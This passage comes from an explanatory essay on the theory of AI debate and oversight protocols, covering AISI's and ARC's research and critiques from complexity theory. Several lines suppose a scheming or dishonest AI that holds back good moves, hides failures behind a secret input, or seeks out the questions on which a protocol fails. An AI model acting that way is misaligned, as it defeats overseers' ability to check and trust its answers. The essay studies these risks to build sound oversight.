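The pessimist can also point to Szeider's calculation that the refutation of ETH did not make any problem easier in practice. A judge or an honest debater who could not solve a problem in September still cannot solve it with OpenAI's algorithm. Computational Complexity adds that the consequences of ETH may be true even though ETH is false. For example, a stronger version of ETH implied that comparing all pairs is close to the fastest way to search a long list of bit strings for two that never have a 1 in the same place. That may still be true, but the false hypothesis is no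 longer a reason to believe it.

This is a strong reply about problems of realistic size, but it replaces a mathematical conjecture with the observation that nobody knows a fast method, which could suddenly stop being true. Optimistic results should also be judged at realistic sizes. A polynomial-time guarantee is of little use if the polynomial is *n*¹⁰⁰, which is larger than 2ⁿ until *n* is nearly 1,000. Some of the positive results meet this standard. In one theorem, the number of bits a judge has to read is small even for a million-bit question, but the theorem assumes two all-powerful debaters who play perfectly.

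### Where researchers stand

AISI states in its research agenda that all current debate protocols are insufficient in some way. Its best argument for further theoretical work is that theory makes the problem precise. Nobody has a good definition of a scheming model, but whether a debater could earn more reward by playing differently is a well-defined question. Proofs then show which assumptions experiments must test. Irving, who led much of this work at AISI, divides the problem into two questions. The first is whether the full tree of arguments would be safe despite small errors, and the second is whether debate training leads to the answers the tree would give. Systematic human bias can make the tree unsafe, and then even perfect debate training does not help. AISI therefore treats optimism about theorems as a reason to do research but not as a reason to deploy.

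The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to look inside the model. Its best argument is that a safe network and one that fails on a single secret input can behave identically in every test but differ internally. AISI's summary of this approach says that even a "galactic algorithm", one far too slow to run, would be a welcome advance in estimating the probability of rare failures. Such an algorithm would show that the estimate is possible in principle, but developers could not use it to check a model.

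Kalai and her co-authors are more sceptical of debate than of theory. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able AIs with the right incentives, and that one of the AIs must tell the truth. Soundness in their single-prover protocols does not depend on any of this. If training goes badly and the prover is dishonest or incompetent, the judge rejects its arguments. That removes some of the most doubtful premises in the safety case, including the premise that debaters won't hold back good moves. But the protocols need robust computations or a low-degree oracle, and neither is available for a contract in which every clause matters.

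Others doubt that this kind of theory is a good guide to computing at all. Recht (2026) argues in *Galactus the Devourer* that complexity theorists have lost sight of the practical problems they set out to study, though he writes about algorithms in general, not oversight. He recounts that in 1965 the mathematician Jack Edmonds defined a "good" algorithm as one whose running time has a suitable bound on every input. Edmonds warned against applying this criterion too rigidly, because it might exclude methods that work well in practice. According to Recht, theorists applied it too rigidly anyway and ended up celebrating algorithms that no computer in the universe could use.

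His criticism is strongest against failure theorems, because the questions on which a protocol provably fails may be ones nobody would ask. It is weaker against guarantees, because Edmonds wanted a bound for every input out of fear that someone might plant unusually hard ones, and a dishonest AI has a reason to do that. If a protocol works on 99.9% of questions, an AI that chooses its own arguments can look for the other 0.1%.
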